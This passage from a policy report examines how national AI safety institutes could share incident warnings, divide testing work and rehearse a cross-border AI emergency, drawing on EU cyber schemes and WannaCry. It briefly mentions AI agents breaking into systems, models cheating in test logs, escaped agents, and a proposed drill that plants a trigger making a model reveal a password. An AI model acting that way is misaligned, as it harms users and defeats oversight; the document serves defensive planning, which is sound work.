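By splitting a notice this way, the Canadian institute could warn other evaluators within minutes without revealing how to reproduce the behaviour. UK AISI could have sent a similar notice in July 2026, in the week before it publicly disclosed its own incident.

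The labels have no legal force, so an institute can't use them to release classified material or override a contract with a developer. They also restrict only who can see the information, not how recipients use it. If the EU's AI Office received an AMBER notice about an American model, it could open an inquiry into the developer without showing the notice to anyone else. A developer that expected this might object to the notice.

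The European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, which took effect in February 2025, addresses this problem for one of the EU's cyber schemes. Everyone involved must use labels where appropriate, and may share and use information only as far as their duties under the Act require. The AI institutes could adopt a similar rule, although a regulator may not be able to promise to ignore evidence of a violation.

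### The EU's reserve of private firms

The same Act created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private security firms that sign contracts before an attack and help when a government asks. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* puts the Reserve's budget at €36 million for 2025 to 2027. That is about €12 million a year, more than CAISI's annual budget.

A national emergency team or crisis authority sends its request through its country's single contact point. The request describes the victim, the possible damage, the risk of spread to other countries, the help needed and what the country has already done. ENISA must reply with a decision within 48 hours, though the firm's experts may start later.

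If several countries ask for help at once, ENISA and the Commission compare the severity of the incidents, the importance of the victims, the risk of spread and each country's own efforts. When requests are otherwise equal, EU member states come first. AI safety institutes could use a similar rule to decide whether Australia or Kenya gets a tester's help first.

The Act also covers matters that the institutes' memorandums leave open. Firms must protect confidential evidence, and their staff need security clearance where a member state requires it. ENISA prepares template agreements, which must include liability terms. Neither ENISA nor the government that asked for help has contractual liability if a firm's work damages someone else's property. If a firm's emergency services aren't needed, the days reserved under its EU-funded contract can go to training, exercises or other preparation.

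Most of the work so far has been preparation. In 2025 ENISA delivered 145 services through the Reserve and an older programme it replaced. Of these, 75 were penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a client's systems to find weaknesses. Firms helped with only four incidents, one of them under the Reserve. Users gave the incident support a perfect score, but four cases are too few to tell how the scheme would cope with a continent-wide attack. Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine* that ENISA declined to disclose services or users, so outsiders can't check how quickly the firms arrived.

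The Reserve's first deployment outside the EU was in Moldova, before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. The normal purchasing procedure would have taken too long, so ENISA negotiated an emergency contract. The case therefore supports signing contracts in advance more than it shows how well such contracts work. The Reserve became fully operational only at the beginning of 2026.

It is also unclear how much the deployment achieved. Pup's *How the EU Rewrote its Cyber Diplomacy Playbook in Moldova's 2025 Elections* describes it as a turning point for EU cyber diplomacy, but also reports that an attack on election day led the authorities to block a whole hosting platform, which took about 4,000 websites offline. Pup does not explain what the EU's experts did about the attack, and the public evidence is not enough to tell whether the damage would have been worse without them.

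Countries outside the EU need to arrange access to the Reserve before an emergency. They need a suitable agreement with the EU and then an authorisation from its member governments, who normally have eight weeks to decide. The authorisation lasts at most a year. Moldova received one in July 2025, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026) would renew it. Ukraine gained access in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026). Most of the AI Network's members don't have access to the Reserve.

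### Joint government teams

The EU's Cyber Rapid Response Teams are closer to what the AI institutes would need, because governments lend their own experts. Lithuania has led the project since 2018, according to LRT (2024). Like the Reserve's firms, the teams come only on request.

In October 2024, eight EU countries sent experts to Moldova for a presidential election and a referendum on joining the EU. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence says the experts first got to know the government's systems, then looked for weaknesses with their Moldovan colleagues. The largest mission so far, in Armenia, ended on 10 June 2026, after a parliamentary election. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *EU Cyber Rapid Response Team concludes deployment* (2026) reports that Latvia sent people from its civilian emergency team and a National Guard cyber battalion.

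| | EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Rapid response teams |
|---|---|---|
| Who helps | Private firms | Government experts |
| Trigger | A request after a serious incident | A request, including for preventive work |
| Cost | €36 million for 2025–2027, from the EU budget | No figure in the official accounts of the missions |
| Recorded use | One incident in 2025 | Moldova and Armenia, among others |

These missions show that eight governments can lend experts to the same country at the same time, which the AI institutes have never done. But the missions took place around elections, whose dates everyone knew in advance, so the governments could choose people early and the experts had time to learn the local network. Neither would be possible in a sudden AI emergency.

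Funding might make it easier for institutes to lend experts. Under the Cyber Solidarity Act, the EU can give grants for technical help that one member state provides to another after a serious attack. The Australia-Canada memorandum on AI safety has each side pay its own costs, which gives a small institute one more reason to refuse a request for help.

The EU first tested the Reserve in its main series of cyber exercises on 10 and 11 June 2026. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* describes imaginary attacks that stopped cross-border trains and disrupted ports. More than 5,000 people took part and had to follow ENISA's procedure for requesting help. Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine joined in, according to the European Commission. ENISA promised reports on the weaknesses it found but does not appear to have published the results, so it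 is unclear how well the procedure worked.

### How WannaCry spread and stopped

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began locking files on Windows computers and demanding payment in bitcoin. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). It spread through a flaw in Windows file sharing, so one infected computer could infect others in other countries without anyone opening an attachment.

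The US National Security Agency (NSA) had found the flaw earlier and built a tool to exploit it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool, and WannaCry's makers put it in their program. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

Marcus Hutchins, a young security researcher in England, found WannaCry's off switch on the first day of the attack. He noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address, so he bought the address for about $10 to track the infections. He didn't know that the program was designed to stop if that address answered. After that, new copies that could reach the address no longer locked any files.

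Other defenders could use this finding only if they understood it. Security teams normally block any address that a malicious program contacts. A team that blocked this one would have disabled the off switch on its own network, so the warning had to include an instruction to leave the address reachable. An AI incident notice could cause a similar mistake if it listed an agent's addresses without explaining what the agent used them for.

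The EU's national teams used their new network in a real emergency for the first time. It let them compare infections and exchange advice, which probably saved some teams from duplicating work. But Hutchins was not acting for any of these teams, and they did not control Microsoft's patches. Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies led the initial response.

Coordination also couldn't make up for the two months in which many organisations had failed to install the patch. About a third of the hospital trusts in England suffered disruption. Some shut down their own systems as a precaution because they had not received central advice early enough. A faster international alert would have done little for hospitals still waiting for that advice. The attack cost the National Health Service £92 million, and Wilkinson and colleagues put the worldwide cost at about $8 billion.

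### What the AI institutes could copy

Contact lists would need hardly any changes to work for AI. Just Security proposes that institutes make a binding commitment to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses borders. That would be slow if an agent is still active, but much faster than the three months news of the Medicare break-in took to reach Australia's AI institute.

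People also have to use their contacts before a crisis. ENISA put the use of shared platforms in 2025 at 81% for the CSIRTs network and 63% for EU-CyCLONe. The crisis officials in EU-CyCLONe, who would brief ministers, may therefore have had less practice with their tools than the technical teams in the CSIRTs network.

Drills are easy to copy too, and the EU's experience suggests starting early. The two EU networks held their first combined exercise on procedures only in 2025, the same year as the first exercise for the political level of a cyber crisis. ENISA's exercise software lets countries replay old scenarios, and Denmark and Latvia each reran one about healthcare. Experienced countries also gave newcomers scenarios they had already adapted. The AI institutes could likewise share a scenario about a model that gives out attack code, so that a small institute would not have to write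 its own.

A common way of naming faults would also help. Cyber teams number publicly known software flaws under the CVE system, so a team in Tokyo and one in Paris can tell whether they are discussing the same flaw. ENISA helps run this system and launched a European database of flaws in 2025. Numbering jailbreaks would be harder because it can be unclear whether two differently worded requests exploit the same weakness, but even provisional numbers would prevent some confusion during a crisis.

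Advance contracts with private testers could work as well, but the developer of a closed AI model would have to sign them too. The Act allows an agreement between the firm, the government and the victim. If the victim is a hospital, these parties can give the firm access to everything on the hospital's network, but not to the model's safeguards.

The EU's rules on who may join its Reserve would also exclude some of the best AI testers. ENISA checks that each firm's owners are based in the EU or another eligible country, and firms must show that they have no conflicts of interest. Many of these testers work for American developers, so an AI reserve might have to accept some of them and disclose their interests.

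Technical indicators would help with some AI incidents more than others. They would work about as well against an escaped agent as against a human hacker. But if a public model gives out attack code, a user can rephrase the request and the model may write the code differently each time, in which case the fingerprint of one malicious file would not match the next.

The contrast between software patches and AI repairs is easy to exaggerate. Windows users also depended on one company for the patch, because only Microsoft had the full source code. But anyone who had a copy of WannaCry could take it apart, which is how Hutchins found the address, whereas an outside tester can only send requests to a closed AI model and study the replies. On the other hand, if a developer repaired a model on its own servers, hospitals would not have to install anything.

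### Whether AI needs its own crisis plan

Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler argue in *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* (Open Forum) that cyber arrangements could put the wrong people in charge of an AI crisis. Australia defines a cyber incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that teaches someone to make a biological weapon may affect none of these. Yet without a separate plan, officials might still use the cyber arrangements, with the cybersecurity minister leading and the Department of Home Affairs coordinating.

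The people who understood the problem might then be missing from the first meeting. Grundy and Sadler want AI developers, data centre operators and AI safety experts to be familiar with Australia's emergency system before a crisis. They also want officials to agree in advance who may order a response, such as restricting access to a model or restoring an earlier version. A cyber team that knows how to clean an infected network has little experience of such decisions.

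The obvious reply is that a second system would slow the response. When a hospital's computers fail, nobody may know for hours whether the cause is a criminal, an AI agent or a bad software update. With two plans, officials would have to decide which one applied before they knew what had happened, or follow both and risk conflicting instructions. Wilkinson and colleagues found that crisis-driven governance works best when it builds on existing institutions, but their paper is mainly about reforms made after a crisis, so it supports this reply only indirectly.

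The incidents of 2025 and 2026 partly support each side. The three involving AI agents were break-ins or attempted attacks, which cyber teams know how to handle, but the incident involving Grok's images was neither. In the Medicare case, Australia's cyber intelligence agency heard about the break-in four days before the AI Safety Institute did, which is the sort of omission that Grundy and Sadler fear.

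The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Grundy and Sadler would put their AI plan inside Australia's existing crisis framework and keep its coordinating body, which seems the better design. Cyber teams could respond first whenever a computer system was under attack, but they would have to bring in the AI institute within an hour if a model might be involved. If a chatbot was helping someone make a pathogen, the health and security authorities should lead from the start, and the AI institute should test the model for them.

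## Proposals for dividing the work in advance

Australia has no plan for an AI crisis, and the Network's members have published no plan for dividing emergency work among themselves. Researchers have been suggesting ways to divide it since before the members first met in November 2024.

### Four proposals

*Safer together* (2024), an article by the think tank The Future Society on the OECD's AI website, suggests that institutes specialise. One could concentrate on responding to incidents and another on technical evaluations, and each would use the others' work. They would then compete less for the same few experts. The think tank also wants institutes to recognise one another's evaluations. In a crisis, the Canadian institute could then act on a British result without repeating the test, provided it trusted the British method.

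Specialised institutes need someone to connect them, so The Future Society compares three kinds of secretariat. The last column of the table is an estimate of how each would cope with an emergency.

| Secretariat | Main advantages | Main drawbacks | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotates among members, like the G7 presidency | Every region influences the agenda | Priorities shift, and knowledge gets lost at each handover | The number to call keeps changing |
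| Permanent, in one country, like the World Bank | Stable staff and long-term planning | The host may dominate | Probably fastest, unless the host caused the incident |
| Part of the UN or OECD | Wide reach, legal immunity, shared funding | Slow procedures, less focus on the most advanced models | Neutral, but may be slow to get data from companies |

Britain's role as Network Coordinator is closest to the one-country model, though without a permanent staff. The July 2026 incident in UK AISI's own tests exposed a weakness of this arrangement, because if it had required a joint response, the coordinator would have had to organise an inquiry into itself. The OECD could become an alternative host. Its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, has described a common framework for reporting incidents that could grow into an international response centre, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide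 to International AI Safety Coordination*.

Adan and colleagues propose sorting participants into tiers. Core members, with established institutes, would vote, lead working groups and have access to everything the Network shares. In return, they would take part in all its activities and maintain strong cybersecurity. Associate members and observers, the two roles suggested for China, would have fewer rights. The secretariat would have permanent seats for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and one to three rotating seats for the other core members.

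A tiered system would require members to agree on who belongs in which tier and, ideally, to set up a joint fund. Tiers would save time in an emergency because officials would already know who may see shared material. But they rank countries by how developed their institutes are, which is a poor predictor of who can help. Kenya might well be only an associate member, yet it wrote ten new fraud tasks for the Network's third exercise. The hold on British access in 2026 also makes a permanent American seat look less like a guarantee of stability.

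After the uncoordinated reaction to Grok's images, Just Security proposed ways for governments to share information. It wants a binding deadline of 24 to 48 hours for exchanging incident data, and it wants governments to sign notification agreements similar to nuclear hotlines. These agreements would need no new treaty body and could take effect within months. A country that received a notice would have a minimum duty to respond, set low enough for every signatory to meet. Just Security doesn't define that minimum, but it could be as little as confirming receipt, naming a contact and reporting whether anyone in the country is affected.

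Governments would first have to define an incident and give their institutes legal permission to send data abroad. They would also have to decide which countries belong, because Just Security's list includes India and China but leaves out Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea. A deadline also can't speed up reporting of an incident that no institute knows about. In the Medicare case, the deadline period would have started about three months after the break-in.

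In a March 2026 paper for Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues propose that institutes have formal, funded mandates for crisis response as well as research. Governments would define in advance which conditions activate emergency powers, such as demanding data from companies at short notice or temporarily restricting a system. Courts and parliaments would keep these powers in check. Allied institutes would form rapid-response teams, preferably within the Network, to diagnose the threat and help contain it. Countries with less capacity could rely on regional crisis hubs and shared forensic facilities.

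Most of this requires new laws and money in each country, so it would probably take the longest. It could also strain relations with developers. Companies give UK AISI unreleased models voluntarily, and some might be more cautious with an institute that could help take their product offline. But a mandate would at least specify when officials must call their own institute. Australia's AI Safety Institute might then have heard about the Medicare break-in on the day Services Australia opened OpenAI's email.

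### Ways to divide the work

Under any of these proposals, someone would still have to decide who tests what. The institutes could divide the work by risk area, language, stage of analysis or time zone. The table includes only strengths the institutes have demonstrated in public.

| Institute | What it has done | Suitable emergency task |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards for months | Checking whether a repair holds |
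| US | Combined several flaws to take over ChatGPT Agent; searched test logs for cheating | Working out what an attacker could do |
| Singapore | Ran tests in ten languages; tested agents for data leaks | Testing products built on the model |
| Japan | Attacked a model in Japanese; compared human and AI graders | Testing the repair in Japanese |
| South Korea | Attacked a model in Korean; tested agents with Singapore | Testing the repair in Korean |
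| Canada | Graded replies in three languages; helped analyse hacking attempts | Reading logs |
| EU | Ran hacking tests in the third exercise | Repeating hacking tests |
| Australia | Ran hacking tests in the third exercise; brought in outside researchers | Repeating hacking tests |
| France | Supplied an unpublished hacking benchmark | Providing private test questions |
| Kenya | Wrote new fraud tasks | Writing tasks for a fraud case |

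Dividing the work by risk area makes most sense before a crisis, because a team needs months to build its tests and learn a subject. Singapore's work on whole AI products is a good example of a speciality. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains that a product adds filters, tools and memory to a model, and each can fail separately. The institute and its Korean counterpart gave agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service. Some agents did the job correctly but mishandled sensitive data. If a model gave out attack code, a developer might repair its own chatbot while another company's coding assistant, built on the same model, kept giving out the code.

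Dividing tasks by language works well for checking a repair because institutes can do their parts at the same time. The drawback is translation, which changed the meaning of some prompts in the second joint exercise. Graders would also need shared examples of what counts as a harmful reply.

If the institutes divide the work by stage, one writes the attacks, another runs them, a third grades the replies and a fourth combines the results. Only the institute that runs the attacks needs access to the model, which is a big advantage when access is scarce, although the developer may have to let that institute share the logs. But a delay at one stage holds up all the later ones, and a badly written set of attacks spoils the work at every later stage.

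Dividing the work by time zone, as Five Eyes analysts already do, keeps it going overnight. Suppose everyone works from 8 am to 6 pm local time. In winter, Tokyo starts just as Washington stops, and London starts an hour before Tokyo finishes, so someone is always at work. In summer, there is a one-hour gap between Washington and Tokyo. Washington's hours never overlap with Tokyo's, so the American team would have to hand over in writing or stay late.

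The best combination is probably to assign risk areas before a crisis and to divide by language and time zone once it begins.

### What to test first

Even several institutes together can't test everything in three days. According to UK AISI's summary, France's INESIA advises starting from the decision at stake and asking which results would change the next step. In the attack-code example, a minister might have to decide whether to press the developer to take the model offline. Evidence that the repair fails would affect that decision, but a precise ranking of ten rival models wouldn't, so the ranking can wait.

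INESIA's light first tests can give a rough estimate of how often attacks still succeed. Suppose an institute sends the repaired model 60 different requests for attack code and none succeeds. If the requests are a fair sample, the true success rate is probably below 5%, because at a 5% rate, 60 failures in a row would happen only about one time in twenty. When no attempt succeeds, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

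A success rate of 5% would still be dangerous, since a user who tried 20 independent phrasings would get the code about two times in three. After 300 failed requests, the upper limit on the success rate falls to about 1%, and that user's chance of getting the code falls to less than one in five. Skilled attackers don't choose their requests at random, so even this estimate may be too optimistic.

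INESIA also asks evaluators to state the limits of their tests, so the minister should be told "no success in 60 attempts, all in English" rather than "the repair works".

### A 72-hour example

The following emergency and staff numbers are invented. An American company's closed model gives out attack code, and the company has prepared a fix but hasn't released it. Five institutes have available specialists, who each work 10 hours a day for three days.

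| Institute | Free specialists | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 20 | 600 |
| US | 15 | 450 |
| Singapore | 6 | 180 |
| Japan | 6 | 180 |
| Canada | 4 | 120 |
| Total | 51 | 1,530 |

The institutes could divide these hours by giving each task a first owner, which leads it, and a second owner, which does a smaller share and can take over.

| Task | First owner and hours | Second owner and hours | Total |
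|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the fault and find similar requests that work | UK, 100 | US, 50 | 150 |
| Attack the repair in English | UK, 240 | US, 120 | 360 |
| Work out what an amateur could do with the code | US, 180 | UK, 100 | 280 |
| Test rival models | UK, 100 | Singapore, 30 | 130 |
| Test products built on the model | Singapore, 120 | US, 60 | 180 |
| Attack the repair in Japanese | Japan, 180 | Singapore, 30 | 210 |
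| Read logs for errors and cheating | Canada, 90 | US, 40 | 130 |
| Combine the results and write a summary | UK, 60 | Canada, 30 | 90 |
| Total | 1,070 | 460 | 1,530 |

The plan should change as results come in. If the repair fails in Japanese on the first morning, for instance, the Japanese team has answered the most urgent question and can spend most of its remaining hours helping the developer's engineers understand why it failed.

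To see which assumption matters most, the next table changes one at a time.

| Change | Hours left | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, Japan and Canada get access a day late | 1,370 | 10% |
| Everyone works 8 hours a day | 1,224 | 20% |
| Singapore, Japan and Canada get no access | 1,050 | 31% |
| The UK gets no access | 930 | 39% |
| Every government keeps half its specialists for other work | 765 | 50% |
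| Only the US has access | 450 | 71% |

Access matters most. If Britain hired five more specialists, it would add 150 hours to the total, while reliable access for the specialists it already has would protect 600. The US-only case is plausible. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* notes that CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with five leading developers. Other institutes have fewer agreements, and Washington can interrupt their access.

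The number of available specialists is hard to predict. UK AISI has only about 100 employees, so an estimate of 20 available testers may be too high.

Total hours also understate the damage. If Singapore, Japan and Canada get no access, the total falls by less than a third, but the Japanese tests and the night shift disappear completely. With only London and Washington at work in winter, nobody would test the model for nine hours out of every 24. Even a one-day delay could do harm if the Japanese team found a flaw in the repair just after the minister had decided to accept it.

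The totals understate how much Britain and Singapore could do. Testing rival models takes 130 hours and doesn't require access to the faulty one, so both countries could do it. They could also help read the American logs if the developer agreed. That permission may be easier to get than access to the model, and it would give some of the idle specialists work.

### If a partner withdraws

The Future Society itself raises the main objection to specialisation. In *Safer together*, it warns that institutes relying on each other in critical areas could face serious consequences if political changes or diplomatic tensions ended their cooperation. GOARN lost one of its main contributors in this way when the American health agency suddenly broke with WHO. An institute can also drop out for non-political reasons. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months after its own incident in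 July 2026.

The natural response is to give every critical task two owners. In the example, second owners use 460 of the 1,530 hours, or 30%. If Britain dropped out on the first morning, an American team would already be preparing to attack the repair and could move people over from less urgent work, instead of having to start a new task in the middle of a crisis.

Assigning a second institute to a task does not protect against an event that stops both institutes. Suppose each is unavailable 10% of the time. If the causes are unrelated, both will be unavailable 1% of the time. If the cause is always shared, such as a developer refusing all outside tests, both will be unavailable 10% of the time and the second institute adds no protection. The British and American institutes are a weaker pair than they seem, because both depend on American developers and the US government can interrupt British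 access.

The EU's AI Office might be a better partner for Britain on hacking tests. It ran such tests in the third exercise and has the legal power to request access to models on the European market. It might not get access within three days, but it wouldn't depend entirely on the developer's goodwill.

A second owner also has to stay in practice, for example by swapping roles with the first owner in each exercise. Small institutes can't do this for more than one or two tasks, so the members should probably reserve second owners for the few tasks whose results would change a government's decision, such as trying to break the repair and working out what an amateur could do. For tests in a particular language, the second owner could be a university with native speakers.

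The reply is convincing when one partner has an accident or a political quarrel, but not when the American government restricts access for everyone else. When access is restricted, the other institutes can prepare only by practising on open-weight models and the public versions of closed ones.

### When to do the same work twice

A second owner can also repeat the first owner's work as a check, which is worth the extra effort when a mistake could lead to a decision that is hard to reverse. If an institute wrongly reports that a repair works, the model stays online and criminals keep using it. A small mistake in ranking rival models would do much less harm.

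If two institutes run the same file with the same AI grader, they may repeat each other's errors instead of catching them. To check the repair, the American team should therefore write its own attacks and use a different grader.

A small sample is often enough to show that an AI grader's work needs a closer check. In the second exercise, an AI grader passed 359 of one model's Japanese replies, but people found 40 of those unacceptable. If a second institute had reread just 20 of the 359, chosen at random, it would have had about a nine-in-ten chance of finding at least one bad reply. Rereading all of them would have taken about 18 times as long. A single bad reply wouldn't show how unreliable the grader was, but it would be a good reason to read more.

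If two careful institutes still disagree about whether the repair holds, ministers should see both results, because an average of the two would be useless to them.

### A minimal agreement

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements before a crisis and keeping them ready to use. Their example is the amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, that governments adopted in Kigali in 2016. An American-led draft covering a group of refrigerant gases had been ready years earlier. They think such a draft needs a fixed core, separate modules for different kinds of crisis, and enforcement through existing bodies. For the institutes, the core could fit on two pages.

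The hardest clause to write may be the one that defines when the agreement applies. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests eight criteria on ten incidents. It classifies each incident as an "escalate", which calls for international coordination, an "alert", which calls for help or information, or a "discard". Three kinds of event escalate immediately, even if nobody has been harmed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and the developer's loss of control. Other incidents usually have to cause severe harm across borders to be escalated.

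Of the ten incidents, five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. The criteria worked well for sudden, serious events but less well for harm that builds up gradually. Grok's images, for example, reached the threshold only when the testers counted them together.

These criteria may be too strict for pooling. A public model that gives out attack code isn't among the automatic triggers, so it might count only as an alert until someone used the code to do serious harm. By then, the institutes would have missed the best time to test the repair. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado also point out that a threshold works only if it is clear who has which data at each stage. Early in an incident, the developer may have much of that data.

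A simpler rule would let any member ask for help when it can't finish an urgent analysis in time. The eight criteria could then help the others decide how much of their own work to drop. The rest of the agreement could contain:

- a contact in each institute who is on duty at all hours;
- a deadline of two hours for answering a request, with the right to refuse;
- a list of critical tasks with two owners each;
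- developers' advance consent for named institutes to test the same version of a model and exchange logs;
- labels for who may see each finding;
- rules on who directs lent staff, who pays them and who is liable for damage;
- the name of the institute that combines the results;
- a duty to warn partners immediately after losing access or deciding to withdraw.

Developers' consent is the only item that requires a signature from outside government. The 72-hour example suggests it is also the most valuable, although an American export order could still override it.

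The Canadian institute's advice on reporting, published by ISED, would provide a minimum for the combined report: the purpose of the tests, the method, the model's version and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. People could easily forget to report conflicts of interest in a crisis. For example, an institute that had tested the model before release and missed the fault would have a reason to play down the fault.

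No published agreement between institutes lists critical tasks and their owners, but Australia and Canada could add such a list to their memorandum.

### Drills

Governments have already rehearsed AI emergencies, mostly through discussion. In June 2024, more than 50 experts from the US government, other governments and companies spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Virginia working through an imagined AI security incident, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since held a second exercise and planned to use the lessons in a playbook for governments and companies, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

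UK AISI worked with the research organisations RAND Europe and Mila to develop exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 officials in each country played cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. This is useful practice for the people who would receive the institutes' findings, but these exercises do not appear to have required several institutes to test a model together under time pressure.

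A drill for the institutes could use an open-weight model, which wouldn't require a developer's permission. An outside organiser would alter the model so that it revealed a made-up password in response to a certain kind of request. The organiser would then call the duty officers at an unexpected hour and give them 24 hours to find the fault, check a supposed repair and send ministers a one-page summary. Because the organiser had planted the fault, everyone could later learn whether the summary was right.

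Halfway through, the organiser could remove one institute to see whether the second owner could take over. The organiser could also give another institute a slightly different version of the model to see whether anyone noticed. The most useful measurements would be the times to the first reply, the first working test and the final summary.

Such a drill would leave out the hardest part, getting access to a closed model. The institutes could rehearse that separately. On an ordinary working day, each could ask a developer to set up the accounts it would need in an emergency, then record how long this took.
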